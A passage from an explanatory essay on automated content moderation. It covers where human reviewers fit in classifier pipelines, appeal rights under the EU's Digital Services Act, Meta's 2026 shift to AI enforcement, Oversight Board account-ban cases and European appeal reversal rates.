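A classifier that isn't accurate enough to remove posts on its own can still be useful if people check some of its work. How well this protects users depends on where in the process people check. The table compares four options for a site that receives 100,000 posts a day, assuming each reviewer makes 480 decisions a day, or one a minute for eight hours.

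| What people do | Delay for users | Reviewers needed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | None | None | Prevents bad rules, but not mistakes in applying good ones |
| Review every post before publication | Every post waits | About 208 | Catches both kinds of error, if the reviewers are right |
| Review the 5% of posts the classifier is least sure about | Those posts wait, or stay up until someone reads them | About 10 | Catches doubtful decisions, but not confident mistakes |
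| Check a random 1% of automatic decisions | None | About 2 | Shows how often the system is wrong, but corrects only the mistakes in the sample |

Kiritchenko and colleagues also mention letting users opt out of automated decisions entirely. If many users did, the site would need almost as many reviewers as it would if people checked everything.

### How scores decide what people see

Reviewing doubtful cases is the cheapest way to correct many mistakes, but the platform has to find those cases. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of filling a reviewer's queue. One puts the posts with the highest toxicity scores first. The other ranks posts by uncertainty, where p is the model's estimate of the probability that a post is toxic:

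uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues applied this measure to annotators' predicted votes. It is highest when p is 0.5. The woman's post about the bus scored 0.74, so its uncertainty is 0.19. An open threat that scores 0.97 has an uncertainty of 0.03. The first queue puts the threat ahead of her post, and the second reverses the order.

The team, from Google and Jigsaw, trained several versions of BERT on Wikipedia comments. They tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, with a simulated reviewer who could check between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The accuracy of model and reviewer together is:

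combined accuracy = model's accuracy + share reviewed × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed posts that the model would have got wrong. Suppose a model is right 92% of the time and a person reviews 5% of posts. If the model is wrong about one in ten of the reviewed posts, combined accuracy is 92.5%. If it is wrong about four in ten, combined accuracy is 94% for the same amount of work.

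Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, the combined system's AUC by about 0.01 and its average precision by about 0.05. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the review queue improved AUC more than any change to the model did. When the reviewer could check a large share of comments, they eventually found more of the model's mistakes with ranking by score, but the combined system's AUC was still lower than with ranking by uncertainty.

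These results assume a simulated reviewer who is always right, but real reviewers make mistakes. Reviewing only uncertain cases also misses errors that a model makes with high confidence. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that this may happen with reclaimed words and counter-speech, which models have often misread. A platform that reviews uncertain cases therefore also needs to check a random sample of confident decisions.

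Ranking by score makes more sense when posts stay up until someone reads them, because the worst ones are then the most urgent. Facebook ranked suspected terrorist content this way in 2018, according to Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach's *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). Specialists read the highest-scoring posts first, and the software removed a post by itself only when its confidence level suggested that it would be more accurate than they were. Gorwa and colleagues find this claim strange, since specialists' judgements are normally the standard for measuring accuracy. It could be true if Facebook compared both with the agreed verdict of several specialists, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

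A model's confidence also doesn't indicate how many people will see a post. Kiritchenko and colleagues suggest predicting which posts are about to spread widely and having moderators check those.

### What 21 reviewers are worth

Suppose a platform sends 10,000 flagged posts a day to reviewers and is considering removing them automatically instead. The classifier gives these posts an average score of 0.87, and its scores are calibrated, so 87% of the posts are abusive. If each reviewer handles 480 posts a day, automatic removal would replace about 21 reviewers. It would also wrongly remove about 1,300 posts a day, or 62 for each reviewer replaced.

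That assumes the reviewers would have saved every harmless post from removal. If they wrongly approved the removal of half of those posts, they were preventing only 650 wrongful removals a day. The case for keeping the reviewers therefore depends on how accurately they judge posts.

The average also hides a better choice. Suppose half of the posts score 0.98 and the other half 0.76.

| Posts removed automatically | Reviewers saved | Posts wrongly removed per day |
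|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | About 21 | 1,300 |
| Only the 5,000 that score 0.98 | About 10 | 100 |
| Only the 5,000 that score 0.76 | About 10 | 1,200 |

If the platform automates only the first half, it gets half the saving with one thirteenth of the wrongful removals. This could still be unfair, because the score of 0.98 would be calibrated even if all 100 wrongly removed posts were in African American English (AAE). The platform therefore has to check the errors for each group separately.

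If the platform automates all 10,000 removals and has one reviewer check a random 500, the reviewer will find about 65 mistakes. From this sample, the platform could estimate that the true error rate is probably between 10% and 16%, and it would soon notice if the scores stopped being calibrated. The check would not help the people who wrote the other 1,235 harmless posts that were removed.

### What happened in 2020

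Platforms relied more on automated moderation in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced them to send moderators home. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, up from 6.1 million in the previous quarter. The company said it had chosen to remove too much rather than too little. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 25% to 50%, and YouTube restored about 160,000 videos, roughly four times as many as in the previous quarter.

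In the same three months, Facebook acted on 911,000 posts about suicide and self-injury, down from 1.7 million. On Instagram, it acted on less than half as much child nudity and sexual exploitation as before. Facebook attributed the declines to having fewer reviewers. The loss of reviewers therefore seems to have increased false positives on one platform and false negatives on another.

The figures can't show how much less accurate moderation became, because neither company ran a controlled experiment, people were also spending more time online, and those who appeal are not a random sample. But the changes are too large to ignore, and both companies attributed them to the shortage of reviewers or to their own response to it.

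In 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the new automated processes should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. In 2026, it wrote that the processes had become permanent and many of the safeguards were still missing. Meta's plan to replace most of its content review staff with AI suggests that the shift to automation is continuing.

### When review is not control

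A platform can truthfully say that a person reviews its decisions even if that person almost never changes one. Several conditions determine whether the reviewer has any real control.

A reviewer who makes 480 decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute per case, which is enough time to judge an insult but not to watch a ten-minute video. Hard cases may need several people. Meta's systems flagged one video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times. Two reviewers then reached opposite conclusions, so the video went to specialists, who decided that it broke no rule. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, agreed with the specialists in 2024.

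People often accept a machine's suggestion even when they could have seen it was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For beginners, the figures were 80% and 20%. Moderators have different training and decide much faster, so these figures don't apply directly to them, but there is little reason to expect them to avoid this bias.

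A platform can measure how much reviewers defer to the machine's score by giving high scores to posts it knows are harmless, adding them to the queue, and comparing the results with those of reviewers who see no score. It can also hide the score until the reviewer has made a decision.

Language models may make it harder to notice when reviewers defer to the machine. Kath and colleagues describe models that summarise long threads and video transcripts for reviewers and draft explanations of decisions. This saves time, but a reviewer who reads only the summary depends on what the model kept. If the model reduced the woman's post to "user tells someone to go back where they came from", the reviewer would uphold the removal. A reviewer could also wrongly allow a harmful post, because language models often leave out toxic expressions when they explain a text.

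A reviewer who relies on machine translation may repeat the classifier's mistake. Activists and journalists in the Middle East have said that Facebook's software removed their accounts after misreading their posts as support for terrorism. According to Kiritchenko and colleagues, Facebook acknowledged that such decisions need a moderator with regional and language expertise.

Reviewers need to be able to overrule the software without being punished. *The Verge* reported in 2019 that moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix were expected to match the company's view of the correct decision 95% of the time. Such targets make decisions consistent, but they discourage reviewers from saying that a rule leads to the wrong decision. Someone has to collect reviewers' objections and pass them to the people who write the rules.

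**Harm to reviewers.** In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to US moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In 2024, a Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook content for a contractor. They were involved in a lawsuit over their working conditions, so they may not be typical of moderators. Das, Dang and Lease found in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020) that blurring images until the reviewer chose to reveal parts of them reduced the emotional impact without making the work slower or less accurate.

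The choice of review queue probably matters too, because ranking posts by harm score gives reviewers the worst material all day, while ranking by uncertainty gives them more ambiguous and harmless posts.

### Objections to automation itself

Better reviewers and better classifiers would not satisfy everyone. Gillespie (2020), in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, argues that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, it isn't clear that they should. Gorwa and colleagues give three reasons for concern:

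- Automation makes decisions harder to understand. Users often can't tell whether software was involved, and outside researchers can't inspect the databases of banned content.
- It can spread unjust rules quickly around the world. Even a perfectly accurate classifier has to use someone's definition of offence, which will suit some groups better than others.
- It can hide the fact that moderation is political. When Facebook said that it removed 99.6% of terrorist propaganda before anyone reported it, the figure covered only al-Qaeda and ISIS, and left open who else counts as a terrorist.

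The second objection also applies to human moderators. Facebook once had a rule that protected racial groups from hate speech but not subgroups such as "black children", and moderators who followed it would have done the same harm as software. Automation applies such a rule faster and removes the people who might have complained about it.

Llansó (2020), in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, objects that filtering is a form of prior restraint, even if the software makes no errors. Prior restraint blocks speech before anyone hears it, instead of dealing with it afterwards. Llansó, van Hoboken and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, point out that software that judges and blocks posts before publication fits this definition exactly. They accept that people broadly support such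 filters for spam, malware and child abuse material, but warn against extending them to other speech and say that no law should require platforms to automate moderation.

Using human reviewers doesn't remove the objection about prior restraint. A site where people approve every post before publication restrains more speech in advance than one where software removes posts later. That objection concerns when the decision is made, whereas who or what makes it matters more to someone worried about opacity.

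European law doesn't ban prior restraints, but courts examine them closely. Vargas Penagos (2025) explains in *The digital prior restraint* that the EU's Court of Justice requires "a particularly tight legal framework" for upload filters, which check posts before publication. Yet in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights said that some moderation after publication, or automatic filtering, was desirable for finding clearly unlawful comments quickly. Together, the rulings seem to allow filters aimed at obvious violations if users have strong procedural protection.

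The main reply to all these objections is that there is too much content for people to review by hand. After a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Software blocked about 1.2 million of these attempts. If each reviewer made 480 decisions a day, checking all 1.5 million attempts in one day would have taken more than 3,000 reviewers.

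This is a strong argument for matching known material, as the software did, but a weaker one for using classifiers to judge new posts, which Gorwa and colleagues consider more likely to produce mistakes. Even a correct match doesn't show why someone posted a video. YouTube's systems removed thousands of videos that activists had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria.

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that at this scale the relevant questions are which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. That is a sensible way to design a system, but it offers little to someone whose post was one of the 1,300 wrongly removed. Llansó and colleagues describe the same tension between judging a system by its statistics and judging each case, the usual approach in human rights law. They want people to be able to examine both individual decisions and the system that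 produced them.

Both sides use spam filters as an example. Llansó and colleagues say that online media without AI would feel like an inbox without a spam filter. Gorwa and colleagues also see a warning in spam filters, because they work so smoothly that hardly anyone now asks who decides what counts as spam. Both points are right. An unnoticed filter for political speech would be more worrying than one people argued about, even if the unnoticed filter made fewer mistakes.

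Another argument for automation is that it spares reviewers from seeing disturbing material. EFF calls this its main benefit, but notes that the people who label training data see similar material. The benefit is clearest when software matches uploads against known images. Once someone has confirmed that an image shows abuse, the software can block further copies without anyone looking at it again.

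### Actions that leave the choice to users

Software can avoid some of the conflict by doing something milder than removing a post. In *Quarantining online hate speech*, Ullmann and Tomalin (2019) describe a quarantine modelled on the way antivirus software isolates files. Recipients see a warning and decide whether to view the suspect post. The warning can include the estimated severity, the classifier's confidence and the sender's name. If the system quarantined the woman's post, her friends could still open it.

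Even when posts are quarantined behind a warning, someone still has to train the classifier and choose the threshold, so CRASSH's *Tackling the problem of online hate speech* goes too far in claiming that companies and governments no longer need to decide which messages are acceptable. Many people also won't open a post behind a warning, so a biased classifier would still reduce some groups' audiences. Quarantine protects only the person who would have read the message, so it does little against doxxing or incitement, where the danger comes from other readers.

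Platforms can also ask users to reconsider a post before sending it. In *Reconsidering Tweets* (2022), Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico describe a randomised experiment on Twitter in which some users saw such a prompt when software classified their draft as offensive. They sent 69% of these drafts unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Users who saw prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who didn't, partly because they wrote fewer such tweets later.

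The effect is small, but the experiment is good evidence that the prompts caused it, and nobody lost the ability to post. A mistaken prompt does less harm than a mistaken removal, but it still does some. A classifier that misreads AAE would keep flagging its speakers' ordinary language as offensive, and some speakers might start to avoid using it.

A design change can work without a classifier. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that after the game *League of Legends* began requiring players to opt in to chat with the opposing team, negative conversations fell significantly and positive ones increased. This was not a randomised trial. The change didn't rely on software to classify what players wrote, so there was no risk of it misreading a dialect or mistaking a victim for an attacker.

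A platform can also reasonably automate more decisions when the action is milder. If it put a warning over the 5,000 posts that scored 0.76 instead of removing them, 1,200 harmless posts a day would carry a warning, but readers could still see them. The ten or so reviewers who had been checking those posts could spend longer on threats, doxxing and account bans, where mistakes do the most harm.

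## Appeals against automated decisions

Checking a random 1% of automatic decisions shows a platform how often its software is wrong, but nearly everyone whose post is wrongly removed still has to appeal. An appeal can also provide information that the classifier didn't have. The woman who posted about the man on the bus could explain, "I was describing what someone said to me." If the platform ignores her explanation and reruns the same classifier on her post, the score will still be 0.74 and her appeal will fail.

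### What a usable appeal needs

To get her post back, the woman first has to learn that the platform removed it. She then needs to know which rule she supposedly broke and what evidence the platform is relying on. She needs time to reply, and someone with the power to reverse the decision has to read her reply. If she is right, the platform should restore the post and cancel any penalty.

The Santa Clara Principles and the DSA both cover most of these needs. The Principles are a voluntary standard that academics and advocacy groups published in 2018 and revised in 2021. The last column below follows the DSA's legal text, as published by the Council of the EU.

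| What the user needs | Santa Clara Principles | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Notice of any removal or suspension, in a form the user can still reach after losing the account | A statement of reasons by the time the restriction starts, even if the platform only makes a post less visible (Article 17) |
| The rule and the evidence | The post, the specific rule and how the platform detected the post | The rule, the facts relied on and any use of automation (Article 17) |
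| Time to respond | A chance to add information that the reviewer will consider | At least six months to complain, free of charge (Article 20) |
| A reviewer who can reverse the decision | A person who took no part in the first decision and knows the language and culture | Supervision by qualified staff, and no decision made solely by automated means (Article 20) |
| A remedy | The result, with reasons | Prompt reversal if the complaint is justified, and access to an outside dispute body or a court (Articles 20 and 21) |

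The principles are stricter than the DSA about who reviews an appeal, since the DSA doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who made the first decision. But the principles are voluntary, whereas regulators can fine a platform that breaks the DSA.

The DSA also gives people who report a post the right to complain if the platform leaves it up. The target of a hateful message can therefore challenge a false negative in the same way that its author could challenge a removal.

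An appeal starts with a proper explanation of the decision, which platforms often fail to give. The German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the DSA in 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*. The most common complaint was that a platform had restricted an account, a post or a service without properly explaining why.

### When software may decide a complaint

Under the DSA, software may make the first decision alone if the platform discloses this in its statement of reasons. For complaints, however, Article 20(6) requires platforms to make decisions under the supervision of suitably qualified people and "not solely on the basis of automated means", with no exception for simple cases or high-confidence predictions. Only platforms exempt from the article, mainly micro and small businesses, may leave complaints entirely to software, and they must still give reasons for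 their decisions.

How much a person has to do is less clear. The better reading seems to be that a person must play some part in deciding each complaint. A company could argue that its staff supervise the decisions if they monitor the model and check a sample of its results. But the article already requires supervision, so the words "not solely" would then add almost nothing. Even the stricter reading wouldn't prevent a reviewer from spending five seconds on a complaint and approving the model's recommendation.

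Reading every complaint is affordable for the largest companies. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, counts 45.3 million complaints decided in the second half of 2025 by the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes. At one minute each, reading them would take 755,000 hours, or about 755 full-time reviewers across all the companies. At ten minutes each, it would take about 7,550 reviewers. The real number would be somewhat higher because the companies would also need reviewers in every EU language.

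A user who loses an appeal can take the dispute to any certified outside body, for free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user owes it nothing unless they clearly acted in bad faith. However, the decision doesn't bind the platform, so a user who wins may still have to go to court.

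The DSA's transparency rules (Articles 15 and 42) require platforms to publish system-wide accuracy and error rates for their automated tools, along with how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. Very large platforms must break the accuracy figures down by language. Neither article sets a maximum error rate.

### Meta's promise about account appeals

Losing an account is far worse than losing a post, because the user may also lose years of contacts, photos and customers. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said that people would "continue to play a key role" in the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), dated the same day, lists the final decision on those appeals among the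 tasks of expert teams. This is a stronger promise, because a company could give people a "key role" in appeals and still let software reject most of them.

In July, the *New York Times* reported on people who had lost their accounts and found it nearly impossible to appeal. Constantin (2026) retells two of the cases in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review.

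The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so the DSA should have protected them. Notebookcheck reports that Meta never told Hanson which post was the problem. If so, Meta seems not to have met its duty to state the facts it relied on. Meta also had to tell her about outside dispute bodies when it rejected her complaint. Meta told her she could not request another review, which may have been true of its own process, but she still had other options under EU law.

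The other case involved Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken control of them. If the hackers posted such material, Meta's software may have classified it correctly, but Meta still punished the wrong person. In that case, a better classifier would not have helped, because Meta needed to know who controlled the account. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, without success until the *Times* intervened.

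Meta replied that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, which is a fair answer to anyone who blames the new language models for them. The 60,000 signatures on a petition for human review don't give an error rate, since Meta's apps have billions of users. But Meta's reply doesn't address the appeals, and it had promised that experts would make the final decision on appeals like Hanson's, whichever tool banned her. It is unclear from the reports whether a person or software rejected her appeal, and a week's wait is consistent with either.

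### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes

Meta also said that its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, figures it described as averages from its latest tests (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quoting the *Guardian*).

A relative change is hard to interpret without its baseline. If human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are wrong about 100 of them, a new system with 13% fewer wrongful removals and 10% more correct ones would remove 87 posts wrongly and 990 correctly. Precision would improve from 90% to about 92%, but about one removal in 12 would still be wrong.

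Because AI makes it cheaper to check posts, a company may check more of them and make more mistakes even if its error rate falls. If it checked three times as many posts at an error rate 13% lower, it would make about 2.6 times as many mistakes (3 × 0.87).

An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that wrongly moderated users now find it harder to get help. These accounts are anonymous and can't show how common the failures are, but Meta could respond to them by publishing its test results for each language. It would also need to test appeals separately, because the 13% figure is for enforcement.

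### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June, was the Board's first review of a permanent ban. The banned Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but criticised how Meta had treated both the journalist and the account holder.

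The journalist got the threats removed only because she knew people at Meta. Even then, they had to raise her complaint twice before reviewers dealt with the two posts. According to the Board, a target without such contacts would have had no recourse.

The account holder faced rules that were hard to follow. Two Meta pages gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, one five strikes and the other ten. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. It had barred this one from live broadcasting on ten occasions, but that did not prevent threats in ordinary posts, and the next available penalty was a permanent ban. The Board suggested adding a period in which the user can read but not post.

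The Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, most from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. Some said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board called many of these experiences anecdotal, and people with a grievance are the most likely to comment. Its findings about Meta's rules are better supported, because it compared the published pages and questioned the company. The Board could not learn from this case how Meta handles appeals from banned users, because Meta had referred the case and the account holder sent no statement.

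The Board set out what a fair appeal requires:

- Users can explain in writing why the decision was wrong, perhaps with the help of labels such as "it's satire".
- They can still see the reasons for the ban and reach the appeal form after losing the account.
- The company does not simply run the case through the same automated process again.
- People review borderline cases first, above all where a single violation leads to a ban.

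Having people review only borderline appeals falls short of what the DSA requires. If a model selects those appeals, it may repeat a wrong decision with high confidence, and the appeal would then not reach a person. Under the stricter reading of Article 20(6), a person would take part in deciding every appeal.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered these points as guidance for the whole industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reported that Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update after reviewing the Board's advice. In July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quoted Board member Michael McConnell, who wrote that banned users often find appeal mechanisms "opaque, impractical or unavailable".

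A second account case began on 2 December. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) explains that Meta had banned an Instagram account whose profile picture showed Romanian fascist leaders and whose name contained a racial slur. Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer had judged the picture. Meta referred this case to the Board too, and the user had never appealed to the company. People who had lost their accounts had the most to say about Meta's appeals, but as of June the Board's rules did not let it accept appeals from them.

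### When a correction comes too late

Restoring an account doesn't undo everything the user lost. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, at the height of a national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that the suspension lasted about 90 minutes and that the organisers could not get back into the account for several hours. Although the correction was quick by most standards, the coalition needed the account that afternoon.

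Meta first blamed the suspension on unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. Neither explanation concerned abusive language, so a test of the company's hate speech classifier would not have predicted the suspension. The change of explanation also shows why the reasons in a notice matter, since an organiser who appealed on the first day would have argued against the wrong accusation.

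In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts before the October election. Meta denied favouring his opponent and blamed technical errors. After the electoral court ordered equal treatment, Meta told the court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. The revised Santa Clara Principles suggest faster appeals for political content at election time. Meta's commitment shows that it can provide them, at least for two campaigns under court oversight, but not that it could do so for every user.

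Restoring accounts quickly also risks giving them to thieves. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to Constantin. Reviewers therefore need time to verify a user's identity, especially when the user says that someone else had control of the account.

The DSA lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of its rules. That may not help someone like Hanson if the platform followed every required step but still made the wrong decision.

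### One in a thousand or one in ten

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram. That figure is a share of everything people posted, the vast majority of which Meta never acted on. The same page reports that precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was wrong.

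Both figures can be true. Suppose people publish 100 billion posts and Meta removes 1% of them, the upper limit of the share it reported.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a post is wrongly removed | 100 million ÷ 100 billion | 0.1% |
| Chance that a removal is wrong | 100 million ÷ 1 billion | 10% |

The first figure is close to the false positive rate because almost all posts are harmless. People who are about to post can use it to judge how likely the company is to remove their post by mistake. Someone whose post has just been removed needs the second figure, as does anyone deciding whether appeals deserve careful review.

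Precision has since improved to around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The new AI systems may have contributed, but the overall averages don't show how much of the improvement came from them rather than from other changes.

To estimate precision, Meta has people label a sample of the content it acted on. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third deciding if they disagree. This is a sound way to check whether the company follows its own rules, but it doesn't test whether the rules are good. A labeller who misreads African American English will also count a wrongful removal as correct. The measure covers most enforcement actions on content, but it gives no error rate for account bans, where mistakes do the most harm.

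An average over months also hides short failures. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta called a very brief period. Such a failure, like the wrongful bans on Discord, can be serious for the people it affects but barely change the overall figure.

Two precision figures for the same service may differ. Precision was 96% in Facebook's DSA report for late 2025 and 91% in Meta's global report for mid-2026. The DSA figure is for automated systems in the EU, while the global one also includes decisions by human reviewers, so the difference doesn't show that either is wrong.

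### What appeals reveal about errors

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal against 5% of the removals, and 40% of the appeals succeed.

| | Posts | Share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and restored | 20,000 | 2% |
| Appealed and not restored | 30,000 | 3% |
| Never appealed | 950,000 | 95% |

If users appeal 5% of a platform's removals and the platform reverses 40% of those, the platform could say that it found errors in only 2% of removals, and a critic could say that 40% of the challenged decisions were wrong. Neither figure is the overall error rate, because nobody has reviewed the other 95% of removals. If the platform decided every appeal correctly, the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 97%.

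Now suppose a separate check finds that 90% of the removals were correct, which is close to Meta's figures. Then 100,000 removals were wrong, and appeals corrected only a fifth of them. If the rejected appeals were rejected correctly, the other 80,000 mistakes are among the posts whose authors never appealed. Reviewers who checked a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would expect to find about 84 mistakes, and could conclude that the error rate among such posts was probably between 7% and 10%.

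Appeals can also distort comparisons of how often a platform makes mistakes about different groups. Suppose the platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts by each of two groups. The first group appeals against 20% of these removals and the second against 10%, perhaps because its members don't expect anyone to listen. Even if every appeal succeeds, the platform will record 2,000 mistakes about the first group and 1,000 about the second. If it retrains its classifier on successful appeals, the training data will include fewer corrections for the second group.

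### Reversal rates in Europe

European figures show that a large share of challenged decisions is reversed on review. The figures below for platforms' internal appeals come from the European Commission and from Maynard, who added up the numbers in the platforms' latest DSA reports. The Commission also gives a figure for outside dispute bodies.

| Type of appeal | Period | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
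| Complaints to platforms | Since the DSA began to apply | 165 million | 30% |
| Complaints to very large platforms that disclosed outcomes | Second half of 2025 | 45.3 million | 39%, in whole or in part |
| Disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok before outside bodies | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |

The rise from 30% to 39% does not mean that moderation got worse, because the two totals cover different periods and probably different mixes of services, and the second includes partial reversals. Maynard also warns that the companies report these figures themselves and that TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total. A high reversal rate can be a good sign if it means that a platform is willing to admit mistakes.

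Outside bodies see an even less typical group of cases, because the people who use them care enough to pursue a dispute beyond the platform. The best documented is Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, which hears disputes about six services, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) records more than 1,500 decisions by August 2025, over three-quarters of them against the platform.

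Around two-thirds of the reversals were default decisions, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports. The Centre can rule for the user by default when the platform doesn't supply the disputed content, so these rulings show a lack of cooperation but not whether the original decisions were right. Defaults would make up about half of all the Centre's decisions (¾ × ⅔). If the Centre examined the content in every other case, it disagreed with the platform in about half of them, close to the 52% for all outside bodies.

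The Centre's caseload then grew quickly. In the year to March 2026, it received about 24,000 disputes and issued more than 10,000 decisions, but it could examine the content in fewer than 3,000 of them, RTÉ reports. Many of the disputes came from people who wanted a post removed. According to Euronews (2026), the Centre reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. Appeals can therefore expose missed abuse as well as wrongful removals, but only when someone reported the abuse.

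Account bans are the hardest decisions to check from outside. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists suspended accounts among the disputes it accepts, but the organisation says that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of these cases. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that platforms supplied material in fewer than 150 suspension disputes. In the rest, a banned user may win by default without anyone examining the evidence, and the platform is still free to keep the account closed.
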